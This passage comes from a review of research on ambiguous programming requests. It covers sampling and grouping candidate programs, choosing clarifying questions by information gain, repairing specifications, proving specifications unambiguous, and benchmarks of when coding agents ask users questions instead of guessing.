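No answer eliminates the right group, and each one multiplies that group's share of the weight by at least 2^0.7, or about 1.62. Seven answers raise the share from 1.6% to at least 47%, just short of the threshold, and an eighth raises it to at least 76%. If each question guaranteed only 0.35 bits, the limit would be 15 questions.

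In the experiments, the choice of questions made about this much difference. Questions with the highest information gain guaranteed an average of 0.70 to 0.99 bits, depending on the model, while random questions guaranteed 0.34 to 0.52. Most sessions were much shorter than eight questions, and 77% of the 2,426 runs that Chan and Cotterell compared with the bound ended after one.

The bound does not guarantee a right answer, since the system can still choose a wrong group with a larger prior. It also assumes exact weights, but the system estimates them from 64 samples, which may not include the right program.

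### Results with six open models

Chan and Cotterell tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They compared their system with Wei and colleagues' original setup, in which the model chooses its own queries and decides when to stop. Both could see up to 30 examples. The original setup also had two checks with the testing tool, while the new system could submit only one program. The table gives the results with ten starting examples.

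| Model | Solved, model chooses queries | Solved, Chan and Cotterell | Examples, model chooses queries | Examples, Chan and Cotterell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 12.5% | 17.6% | 27.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% | 26.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% | 22.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% | 18.8 | 19.7 |

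Five of the six models improved, and Olmo3-7B solved almost three times as many tasks. The sixth, Ministral-8B, got worse and used slightly more examples. Even the best result was below o3-mini's 52.7% in the original tests, so the better procedure did not make up for using weaker models.

With one starting example, runs that returned a program had seen 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the first. The averages across all runs in the same tests were 6 to 16. Counting every run that ended without a consistent program as having used all 30 examples roughly reproduces these overall averages. A lower overall average therefore mostly means that fewer runs failed in this way, not that successful runs requested far fewer examples.

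Chan and Cotterell changed only the rule for choosing inputs, to see how the choice of question affected the results. They also tried returning a program from the largest starting group without asking anything. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the models solved with one starting example.

| Method | Olmo3-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses its own queries | 6.3% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
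| Largest starting group, no questions | 15.9% | 21.7% | 13.6% |
| Random input | 24.3% | 35.3% | 15.6% |
| Input least like the earlier ones | 23.5% | 31.6% | 16.2% |
| Input with the most different outputs | 24.9% | 37.8% | 17.0% |
| Highest information gain | 24.1% | 33.5% | 17.1% |

Asking questions clearly helped, but it hardly mattered which ones. The four selection rules differed by at most about six points for any model, and random questions did slightly better than information gain for two of the three models shown. Choosing by information gain needed about one fewer example per run than choosing at random. SampleSy's worst-case criterion, with equal weights for all programs, also gave similar accuracy on a smaller test. If the sample contains a correct program, any of these rules can usually find it within a few questions. Otherwise, finding one requires a new sample.

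Ministral-8B did worse than the original setup under every selection rule, so poor questions can't be the main cause of its weak performance.

More samples alone were not enough to replace the questions. Chan and Cotterell had each model write 112 programs, about as many as their system used in total, and returned one from the largest group that fitted the starting example. With Qwen2.5-32B, this solved 22.4% of tasks, compared with 34.2% for the full system in the same test. The full system did significantly better for five of the six models.

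The procedure is slow for interactive use. It took an average of 102 to 258 seconds per problem, depending on the model, although the original setup took longer. SampleSy takes at most two seconds to choose a question. A spreadsheet user would also have to answer the questions, whereas in CodeARC the hidden function returns correct answers instantly.

### Why a wrong program wins early

In most failures, either the model never produced a program that fitted the answers, or a group of wrong programs gained more than half of the weight and the system returned one of them. The table shows how the runs with one starting example ended. It omits a few runs, which ended without any group gaining more than half of the weight.

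| Model | No program fitted | A wrong program won | A right program won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38% | 40% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 52% | 23% |
| Olmo3-7B | 13% | 63% | 24% |
| Ministral-8B | 40% | 42% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | 36% | 33% |

Olmo3-7B nearly always found a program that fitted the examples, but when one of its groups won, the program was wrong 72% of the time. With an accurate prior, more than half of the winning groups should be right. Chan and Cotterell prove that if the weights are exact and the hidden functions follow the prior, the winning group's weight equals the probability that it is the right group, and the system stops only when that weight is above one half.

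The table slightly overstates the problem, because the testing tool can reject a program from the right group for an error on an input outside the 64. But the researchers also checked directly whether the prior was calibrated, meaning that groups with 70% of the weight are right about 70% of the time. All six models were overconfident, with the largest starting group containing the hidden function far less often than its weight implied.

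If two of the programs for "first" in the list example were programs for "largest" instead, the "largest" group would have seven of the 12, or 58%. The system would then return "largest" without a query, because it queries only while no group has a majority. But "first" and "length" fit the example equally well, and one query on [1, 5] would have shown which of the three was intended.

A higher threshold would make the system ask more often in such cases, but it would also add extra questions when the leading group is right. It would not help if all 64 programs behaved alike, because one group would then have all the weight and every question would have an information gain of zero. This collapse into one behavior also occurs when the request is in words.

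A more varied sample addresses the problem more directly. When Chan and Cotterell increased the number of programs from 2 to 256 in tests with three models, the samples contained more groups and accuracy rose, with no sign of levelling off at 256. Accuracy also varied by 7 to 18 points, depending on the model, across the combinations of prompt and temperature they tried, and no prompt was best for all six models.

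With only a few test inputs, programs that behaved differently on other inputs fell into the same group, so the system reached a majority early and often returned a program that failed the final test. With up to 256 inputs, the right group won less often, but when it did, the returned program was more likely to be correct. The test inputs also have to resemble the ones the program will run on. In the main experiments, the model that wrote the test inputs had all ten of the benchmark's starting examples, even when the model under test had only one. When both had just one, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 34.2% to 28.0%, while the other models' accuracy changed by no more than about two points.

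It is an open question how overconfident these models would be on a real user's task. CodeARC's functions come from programming exercises, and some behave in ways that few people would guess without seeing their names or descriptions. Chan and Cotterell note that the same priors might be better calibrated against programs that people find plausible. A weight of 58% on "return the largest item" may be right for people who give 3 as the output for [3, 1, 2], even if it is much too high for CodeARC.

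## Code written from incomplete instructions: detecting ambiguity from disagreement

A request in words can also fit several programs. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, includes a function that should "remove all elements that occur more than once" from a list. For [4, 4, 3, 5, 5], the answer could be [4, 3, 5], which keeps one copy of each number, or [3], which keeps only the number that never repeats. A language model will often write a program for one reading with no indication that the other exists.

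To detect ambiguous requests, researchers borrowed a technique from program synthesis. Chan and Cotterell's system, for example, samples several programs for the same request and groups them by their outputs on test inputs. If there is more than one group, it treats the request as ambiguous. The sampled groups roughly approximate a version space.

Suppose 14 of 20 sampled programs keep one copy of each number and six remove every copy. Semantic entropy, a common measure of this disagreement, applies the formula for information gain to the two groups' shares of the sample. It is 0.88 bits here and would be zero if all 20 programs behaved alike.

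### Questions drawn from the differences

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this check to decide when to ask the user a question. A language model writes some test inputs, and the system makes many more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. If the sampled programs disagree, the model compares one program from each group, works out which part of the request caused the difference, and writes questions about that part. The system adds the user's answers to the description, and the model writes a final program.

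For the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", ClarifyGPT generated one question, about whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that generates questions for every request, generated five questions. One was about the preferred programming language, although the request already included the first line of a Python function.

ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 problems from MBPP, a collection of beginners' Python exercises, as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. With answers from ten participants, GPT-4's accuracy on the whole set rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-Engineer.

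Mu and colleagues showed participants the benchmark's unit tests rather than having them describe their own tasks. These tests contain expected outputs, so participants could pass on details of the same tests used to evaluate the final program. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because accuracy also rose by almost nine points on a version of the benchmark with about 100 tests per problem. The gain from asking questions also depended on worked examples in the prompts. With a simulated user, GPT-4 gained 7.7 points when each prompt contained three such examples but only 1.2 points when it contained none.

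### Approving or rejecting a test

A model can misread an answer in words just as it can misread a request. TiCoder reduces this risk by asking the user about a specific input and output. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should return true for lowercase sequences joined with an underscore. The request doesn't make clear whether "aa_bb_cc" counts. TiCoder has a language model write candidate programs and candidate tests, such as one in which "aa_bb_cc" gives true. If the user answers "pass" to that test, TiCoder removes the programs that give a different output. If the user answers "fail", it removes the programs that give true, and if the user answers "undefined", it removes none.

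TiCoder first asks about the test that splits the programs most evenly, using the score

min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail).

In the list example, a test that checks whether [4, 4, 3, 5, 5] gives [4, 3, 5] would score 6/14, or 0.43. A test that half the programs pass scores 1, and one that they all pass scores 0.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a TiCoder session for the request "Find the shared elements from two lists". The user rejects one proposed test, which shows that the result should not contain duplicates. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which introduced TiCoder, reports that the first proposed test matched the intended behaviour for 61% of MBPP problems and 73% of HumanEval problems. Users can also keep approved tests with the code to catch later mistakes.

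Fakhoury and colleagues tested two versions of TiCoder with 15 programmers. Each participant completed three tasks, one with each version and one without TiCoder. Without TiCoder, they had to find the one correct program among five. With it, they first answered two questions about tests, then chose from the programs that remained. The average correctness score was 0.40 without TiCoder, 0.84 when participants approved or rejected a proposed output, and 0.64 when they had to supply the output themselves. The 0.64 score was not significantly better than the score without TiCoder. Both versions significantly reduced the mental effort that participants reported.

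One task was to find the smallest missing number, starting from 0, in [1, 2, 4, 6]. Everyone who was shown 0 as a proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply their own answer gave 3. This comparison may overstate the benefit of showing a proposed answer, because participants might also have approved 3 if it had been proposed. A wrong answer from the user removes every valid program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a question.

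In simulations where the user always answered correctly, supplying outputs worked better than approving or rejecting them, because a corrected output can eliminate more programs than a plain "fail". On MBPP, GPT-4-32k's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one approval question and to 84.8% after one question in which the simulated user corrected any wrong output. Four more questions raised these figures only to 83.7% and 85.8%, close to the 87.4% of problems for which the model had written at least one correct program in 100 attempts. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 46 points after five questions, but the gains in its results table average about 33.

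Running the programs on an approved example also worked slightly better than putting examples in the prompt. GPT-4-32k reached 78.3% on MBPP with one of the benchmark's tests in its prompt and only 80.9% with all of them, because it could still write a program that failed a test it had been shown.

### Choosing the most informative question

The system in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) samples programs that pass all the tests so far and has the model write five candidate questions. It then chooses the question with the highest information gain, calculated from how each would divide the programs. A question can be a test for the user to approve or an input for which the user supplies the output. The researchers compared this method with using a question the model wrote without this selection step. In both cases, a reference program supplied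 the answers. The table shows the share of sampled programs that were correct after four questions.

| Problems and model | Approve a test, no selection | Approve a test, highest gain | Supply an output, no selection | Supply an output, highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.8% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 79.6% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4% | 71.3% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
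| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Selection made little difference for the stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, on HumanEval, but it added about 12 points on APPS, a set of harder competition problems. The researchers left out problems that the models already solved almost every time, so the average gain on the full benchmarks would probably be smaller.

Kobalczyk and colleagues gave every sampled program equal weight because a model's probabilities may not match the user's preferences. In a separate animal-guessing game, weighting the candidates by the model's probabilities led to worse questions. This fits Chan and Cotterell's finding that their models' priors were overconfident.

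The paper also distinguishes ambiguity in the request from uncertainty in the model. If a clear problem is too hard for the model, its programs may disagree because they contain different mistakes. Asking the user a question can still add a useful example, but the disagreement doesn't show that the user left anything out.

### Repairing the description

SpecFix, from Jia, Morris and colleagues' *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), uses the groups to rewrite the request instead of questioning the user. It is designed for descriptions that already include input and output examples. The system samples 20 programs, groups them, and selects the largest group that passes all the examples. It then shows programs from the selected and rejected groups, with their outputs, to the language model and asks for the smallest change to the description that allows only the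 selected behaviour. If no group passes, SpecFix first has the model fix a program from the largest group until it passes, then shows the model the versions from before and after the fix instead. It keeps a new description only if the programs written from it agree more with each other and with the examples.

One request was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In 90% of samples, DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of consonants only, although the example showed that both steps applied to vowels. SpecFix added "Additionally" before the second step, and all the new programs were correct. The researchers also adapted ClarifyGPT to answer its own questions from the example. It asked five questions about this request, but four were unrelated to the different readings, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive.

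Across three models and two benchmarks, SpecFix changed 24% of descriptions. Accuracy on those descriptions rose by about 15 percentage points, a relative gain of 34%, and overall accuracy rose by 4.3 points. The new descriptions usually helped other models too, which suggests that many of the problems were in the wording rather than the model.

Most of the improvement came from the examples. In a test with GPT-4o on HumanEval, making the programs agree with each other raised accuracy by 0.9% in relative terms, making them agree with the examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. When a description has no examples, SpecFix has to select the largest group of programs. Rewriting the description then makes the model follow its most common interpretation more consistently, whether or not that is what the user wanted.

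Jia and colleagues also found ambiguous requests for which the programs all agreed. A request to delete "repeating" connections in a graph could mean deleting every copy or keeping the first. The example showed that every copy should go, but all 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept the first, so ClarifyGPT's check would have classed the request as clear. SpecFix caught the mistake only because the request came with an example.

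### When every sample gives the same wrong reading

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested how often a request allows several readings but every sampled program behaves alike, which they call semantic collapse. Collapse is harmless if the programs share the reading the user wanted, and "detrimental" otherwise. Telling the two apart requires knowing the intended behaviour.

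In problem MBPP/294, the function must find the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest integer. For the list ["a", 3, 4.5], the model's programs would return 4.5 instead of the intended 3. A system that relies on disagreement between programs would not detect this ambiguity, because the programs consistently make the same choice. Most people would probably make that choice too, but a colleague could at least ask what "maximum" means for such a list.

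Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs per problem from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They defined a detrimental collapse as a case where all ten programs behaved alike and none passed the benchmark's tests. Depending on the model, this happened on 10% to 16% of MBPP problems and 18% to 32% of problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks. On HumanEval, the rate was just over 3%.

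They then used versions of the problems that Papadakis and other researchers had deliberately made unclear for earlier studies. The programs disagreed more on average (2.8 times as much for Claude Sonnet 4.5), so disagreement is some evidence of ambiguity. But on many problems, the programs still all behaved the same way. On the three altered versions of MBPP, the models consistently produced the same wrong behaviour on 23% to 55% of problems.

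The researchers also simulated ClarifyGPT-style clarification. GPT-4.1-mini asked questions whenever its programs disagreed, and a second language model that was given the intended behaviour answered them. The first column of figures shows how often the system returned a wrong program without asking anything.

| Altered description | Wrong, no question asked | Accuracy without clarification | Accuracy with clarification | Accuracy with original description |
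|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 23.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.3% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 49.7% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 11.0% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 31.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

Clarification recovered most of the lost accuracy on HumanEval, where the altered descriptions still included examples, but less than half on the ambiguous MBPP problems. Some sessions ended with a wrong program even after several questions, because the system can ask only about differences among the programs it has sampled. For example, if two programs for MBPP/294 both return the largest number and differ only on an empty list, the system will ask about empty lists.

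The LiveCodeBench figures are weaker evidence about ambiguity. Making the descriptions less clear barely changed the rate of consistently wrong programs, which was already 32.4% for GPT-4.1-mini with the original descriptions. These contest problems are hard, so the model may have understood many of them but repeated the same mistake in solving them. On MBPP, the rate for this model rose from 11% to between 23% and 50%, which is much better evidence that missing information can lead a model to write consistently wrong programs.

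All three models date from 2025, so the rates may be different for the strongest models of late 2026. A model that programs better would make fewer mistakes on the contest problems. But greater skill would not reveal that the user wants an integer in MBPP/294, because the description omits this.

### What 59 identical samples show

A reading can also go unnoticed because the system sampled too few programs. If the model has a probability ε of writing a program with a different behaviour, k independent samples will all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. To make this at most δ, the system needs

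k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

samples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For ε = 5% and δ = 5%, the result is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. If 59 programs all behave alike, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model has less than a 5% chance of writing anything different on its next attempt.

With fewer samples, another reading is much harder to rule out. The table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of identical samples. The costs are for running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 378 MBPP problems, based on Richter and Papadakis's estimate of about $1.30 per round of samples.

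| Identical samples | Chance of a different behaviour, at most | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $13 |
| 25 | 11% | $33 |
| 59 | 5% | $77 |
| 299 | 1% | $390 |

The limit applies to what the model will write, which may differ from what the user meant. A model whose programs for MBPP/294 always return the largest number would pass with 59 samples or 59,000. The limit also covers only differences that the test inputs reveal. If no test list contains a decimal larger than all its integers, programs that return the largest number and programs that return the largest integer will fall into the same group.

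### Finding the readings a model leaves out

More varied sampling helps somewhat. With GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP problems, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 25 reduced detrimental collapse from 11.1% to 8.5%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced it from 15.1% to 10.3% at no extra cost. Neither change came close to eliminating it. Richter and Papadakis suggest also checking the model's reasoning or internal signals for signs of uncertainty, since these may show alternatives that don't appear in the finished code.

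Another approach is to ask the model directly for different readings. In the animal-guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to make its list of candidates "diverse and representative". The instruction helped more when the sample was small, raising the average information per question from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten candidates but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with 30.

Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous can produce many false alarms. Jia and colleagues had models judge whether descriptions were ambiguous and rewrite the ambiguous ones to state their most likely meaning. GPT-4o rewrote 83% of MBPP descriptions, compared with 32% for SpecFix, and accuracy fell for all three models on both benchmarks. The models chose the meaning themselves in this test, but a system could instead have the model list possible readings, write a program for each, and ask the user only if the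 programs give different outputs. This would filter out readings that make no practical difference. For MBPP/294, it would work if the list included "largest integer".

The system could also show the user an output when all the programs agree. A user who saw that ["a", 3, 4.5] gives 4.5 could reject it, even if no sampled program returned 3. TiCoder's score ranks such a test last because it doesn't separate any programs, so a system would need another reason to choose it, such as an unusual mix of types in the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that tests are still useful when the candidate programs behave consistently.

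### Proving that a specification has one meaning

These methods all depend on which programs or readings the model produces. With a formal specification, a computer can check for ambiguity without sampling. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) introduced a language in which people write only the conditions that the output must meet. A language model writes the code and must prove that the code meets the conditions and that the conditions allow only one output for each input. Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, checks the proofs.

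If q(x, o) means that output o meets the conditions for input x, the proof of unambiguity must show that

q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂

for every permitted input. A second proof must show that at least one output exists. Contradictory conditions fail this second requirement, whereas the models in Richter and Papadakis's tests often wrote the same wrong program for a contradictory description every time.

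The specification for the maximum of a list of integers requires that the result r is in the list and that every item x in the list satisfies x ≤ r. If o₁ and o₂ both meet these conditions, they must be equal, because o₁ ≤ o₂ follows from o₁ being in the list and o₂ ≤ o₁ follows from o₂ being in the list. If r didn't have to be in the list, any large enough number would do, and the proof of unambiguity would fail. The specification also requires the list to have at least one item, since an empty list has no maximum.

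Some tasks naturally have several acceptable answers. An incomplete Sudoku grid may have many solutions, for example, so Henniger and colleagues' specification requires the one that comes first in numerical order. Djinnlang allows ambiguous conditions as building blocks, as long as the finished function resolves them.

Henniger and colleagues tested Djinnlang on a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each completed all 256 required proofs and pieces of code. GPT-6 Astra also completed the 2,106 needed for Djinnlang's own compiler. Failed proofs exposed four mistakes in the compiler's draft specification.

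GPT-6 Astra finished the work on the three test programs in 33 minutes for about $47, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and cost about $1,026. Claude's programs were usually much faster than GPT-6 Astra's, and several hundred times faster on the hardest Sudoku puzzles. The proofs cover a program's outputs but not its speed, so the models were free to make choices that affected speed.

A specification can be proved unambiguous and still not match the user's intention. In a version of MBPP/294, "the largest number in the list" and "the largest integer in the list" could each be proved unambiguous. The programmer would have to write one of them, so anyone reading the specification could see the choice. But if a language model drafts the specification from the original request, it may choose "largest number" again. Language models wrote the specifications for the three test programs, and the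 researchers checked them by hand.

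## Assistants and coding agents: when they ask the user and when they guess

A system that has found two readings of a request still has to decide whether to ask about them. A question takes the user's time, but a wrong guess may take more. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, W the cost of a wrong guess and Q the cost of a question. If the user's answer will settle the matter, the system should ask when

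(1 − p) × W > Q.

If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes and a question takes one, guessing with a probability p = 0.6 of being right loses four minutes on average, so the system should ask. At p = 0.95, guessing loses only half a minute on average, so the system should guess. At p = 0.9, either option takes one minute on average.

The harm from a wrong guess and the delay from a question both vary widely. If a wrong guess would delete a day's work, even a 1% chance of it justifies a one-minute question. But if the user has gone home, an agent that stops to ask may wait until morning. A question is also worth half as much if the answer settles the matter only half the time.

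The system also has to estimate p. If it gives the most likely reading a probability of 0.95 when the true probability is 0.6, it will guess and lose four minutes when asking would have taken one. The models that Chan and Cotterell tested were overconfident, so a system that relied on such estimates would ask too rarely.

### Recognizing ambiguity without acting on it

Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5% of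 ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarification requests even rarer.

The gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it may be smaller than these figures suggest. The models were instructed to answer, which discourages clarifying questions. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their success on the ambiguous ones came partly from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training that rewards helpful-looking answers, but they did not test this explanation. The ten models were also old by 2026, from the generations of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 or earlier.

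A model may also fail to ask because it has learned only one of the readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has learned about only one film has no second reading to ask about. In the paper's method, the model lists possible answers, writes a more specific question for each, and answers those questions several times. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably repeats it. If several answers remain, the model has good reason to ask the user which reading they meant.

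### What agents did in 2026

Agents carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, so a wrong guess can waste much more work. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses (the software around a model that gives it context and runs its tools). The researchers wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete task is to report the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is to produce a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to produce.

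On the incomplete versions, agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The table shows how often agents completed the task without breaking any of its constraints. The last column is an estimate because no user replied to the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task.

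| Problem with the request | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are generous because they assume that any question, however narrow, gets the user to supply everything that was missing.

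These results also give a rough idea of when agents ask. When constraints were missing, no run succeeded without asking, so the 3.2-point gain comes entirely from runs that asked. If 76.5% of those runs would have succeeded with the full information, only about 4% of runs asked. The same calculation for missing goals gives at least 31%. Agents seem to ask mainly when they can't tell what to produce, and rarely when a constraint is missing, because the task still looks complete. They finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints but broke at least one hidden constraint every time.

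The agents could not have guessed every rule, so blaming them for all of these violations would be unfair. But some of the tools gave access to protected information, such as stored credentials, and a careful assistant might check before using those tools.

How often a coding agent asks the user can depend as much on its harness as on its model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on vague instructions for managing software systems. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex harness as in the OpenCode harness. The researchers conjecture that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it. If they are right, developers could get a model to ask more questions without retraining it.

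With a small Haiku model, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked more questions as the user's intent became vaguer, but fewer again at the vaguest level. It asked in 30.2% of runs at the lowest of four levels of vagueness, 33.9% at the second, 63.1% at the third and 49.6% at the fourth. When agents stopped without finishing, they either asked a question or left the task undone without explaining why, and almost never refused outright.

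### Stating an assumption instead

An agent that notices a gap in the request can also state its assumption and continue. Wen, Dong and colleagues studied this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which covers deep research agents that search for sources and write long reports with citations. They first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their queries after seeing an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query included information that the first lacked. Most often this was the scope, such as a period or place, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer.

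The researchers removed such details from benchmark queries and gave the shortened queries to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and wrote the report anyway.

In three of four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, and overlook gaps they can fill with a plausible guess, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. Stating an assumption lets the user correct it, but if it first appears in a finished report, the agent has already done the work. If the assumption is never stated, the user may not notice the problem at all. The shortened queries caused no significant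 drop in how well the cited documents supported the reports, so checking the citations would not reveal that a report answered the wrong question.

### How much asking helps

These studies measure whether agents ask without being told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead told agents to ask and measured how much asking helped. Its 100 tasks were based on freelance software jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, and then wrote the software without further help. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every test.

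The table shows two models' results when they could not ask questions, when they could ask the client questions, and when they had the full requirements from the start.

| Model | No questions | After questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, solved 67% of tasks after asking questions.

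Scores are very low when agents ask no questions, partly because the tests run the software in a fixed way and require particular inputs and outputs. An agent could fail by choosing a different but sensible format that a real client might have accepted.

An agent can misunderstand a requirement even after the client fully explains it. In a separate run after each conversation, the agent answered questions about the requirements. Of the requirements that were missing at first but that the client had fully explained, models got 2.8% to 6.4% wrong.

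The real conversations behind the tasks also suggest that asking early makes sense. In conversations where the client revealed requirements after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter. Early on, the agent has also built less on its assumptions, so it has less work to redo if they are wrong.

### Training models to ask better questions

Researchers have used language models to interview users since at least 2023. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had models ask people about their preferences in tasks such as recommending content. People's answers were often more informative than prompts they wrote or examples they labelled, and answering took them less effort by their own account.

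Later work on coding agents could measure whether the answers to their questions led to working software. Ambig-SWE removed details from reports of real software bugs and let agents question a simulation of the person who reported each bug. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) then trained a model to ask better questions about such reports.

Removing details reduced a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Losing information about the error itself, such as the error message, seemed to do the most harm, followed by losing details of how to fix it, but this order is uncertain.

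The researchers then trained Clariti, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write all its questions before the coding agent started work. After learning from 3,000 examples, it practised with a reward that averaged four scores:

r = ¼ × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄).

- r₁ is the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
- r₂ is the share that aren't generic or similar to other questions.
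- r₃ is the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the original report contains the answer.
- r₄ is the average importance of the information requested. A question about the error scores 0.34, while one about external references scores 0.065.

A set of questions that failed any stage received no reward, so Clariti could not make up for repetitive questions by asking about important topics.

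The table shows how many of 250 bugs the same coding agent fixed when different models asked the clarifying questions. A simulated user answered them from the original bug report, and the agent was given the answers.

| Source of the questions | Average questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 36.8% |
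| Original report, no questions | 0 | 41.6% |

Clariti fixes only three more bugs than GPT-5, so they differ mainly in how many questions they ask. If each question takes a minute to answer, the user spends about 39 minutes on GPT-5's questions for every additional bug fixed, and about 21 on Clariti's.

One bug put unwanted spaces in PDF files. GPT-5 asked for a minimal project that included the intermediate file used to make the PDF. It also asked whether that file contained explicit spaces or "TeX glue", which few users would know. Clariti asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions.

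### Evidence on needless questions

Even Clariti wasted many of its questions, because the original report contained the answer to only about 37% of them, as with GPT-5. A real user might know more than they wrote in the report, or might have forgotten some of it. As the number of questions grew, success levelled off and the share that users could answer fell.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by filling its context with useless text. When they trained without the score for answerability, the agent fixed only 24.4% of bugs, barely more than with no questions. But 34% of the questions asked after this training were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions raised the success rate to 29.6%. So the share of answerable questions can't explain the whole drop.

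To detect needless questions, a test has to include requests that need no clarification. *CONTRA* (2026) uses 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. It measures precision as the share of all questions that match a new item on a list of useful questions for the task. If an agent asks three questions about incomplete tasks, two of which match new items, and one question about a complete task, its precision is 2/4, or 50%. Without the complete task, its precision would be 67%. However, a useful question missing from the list counts as needless.

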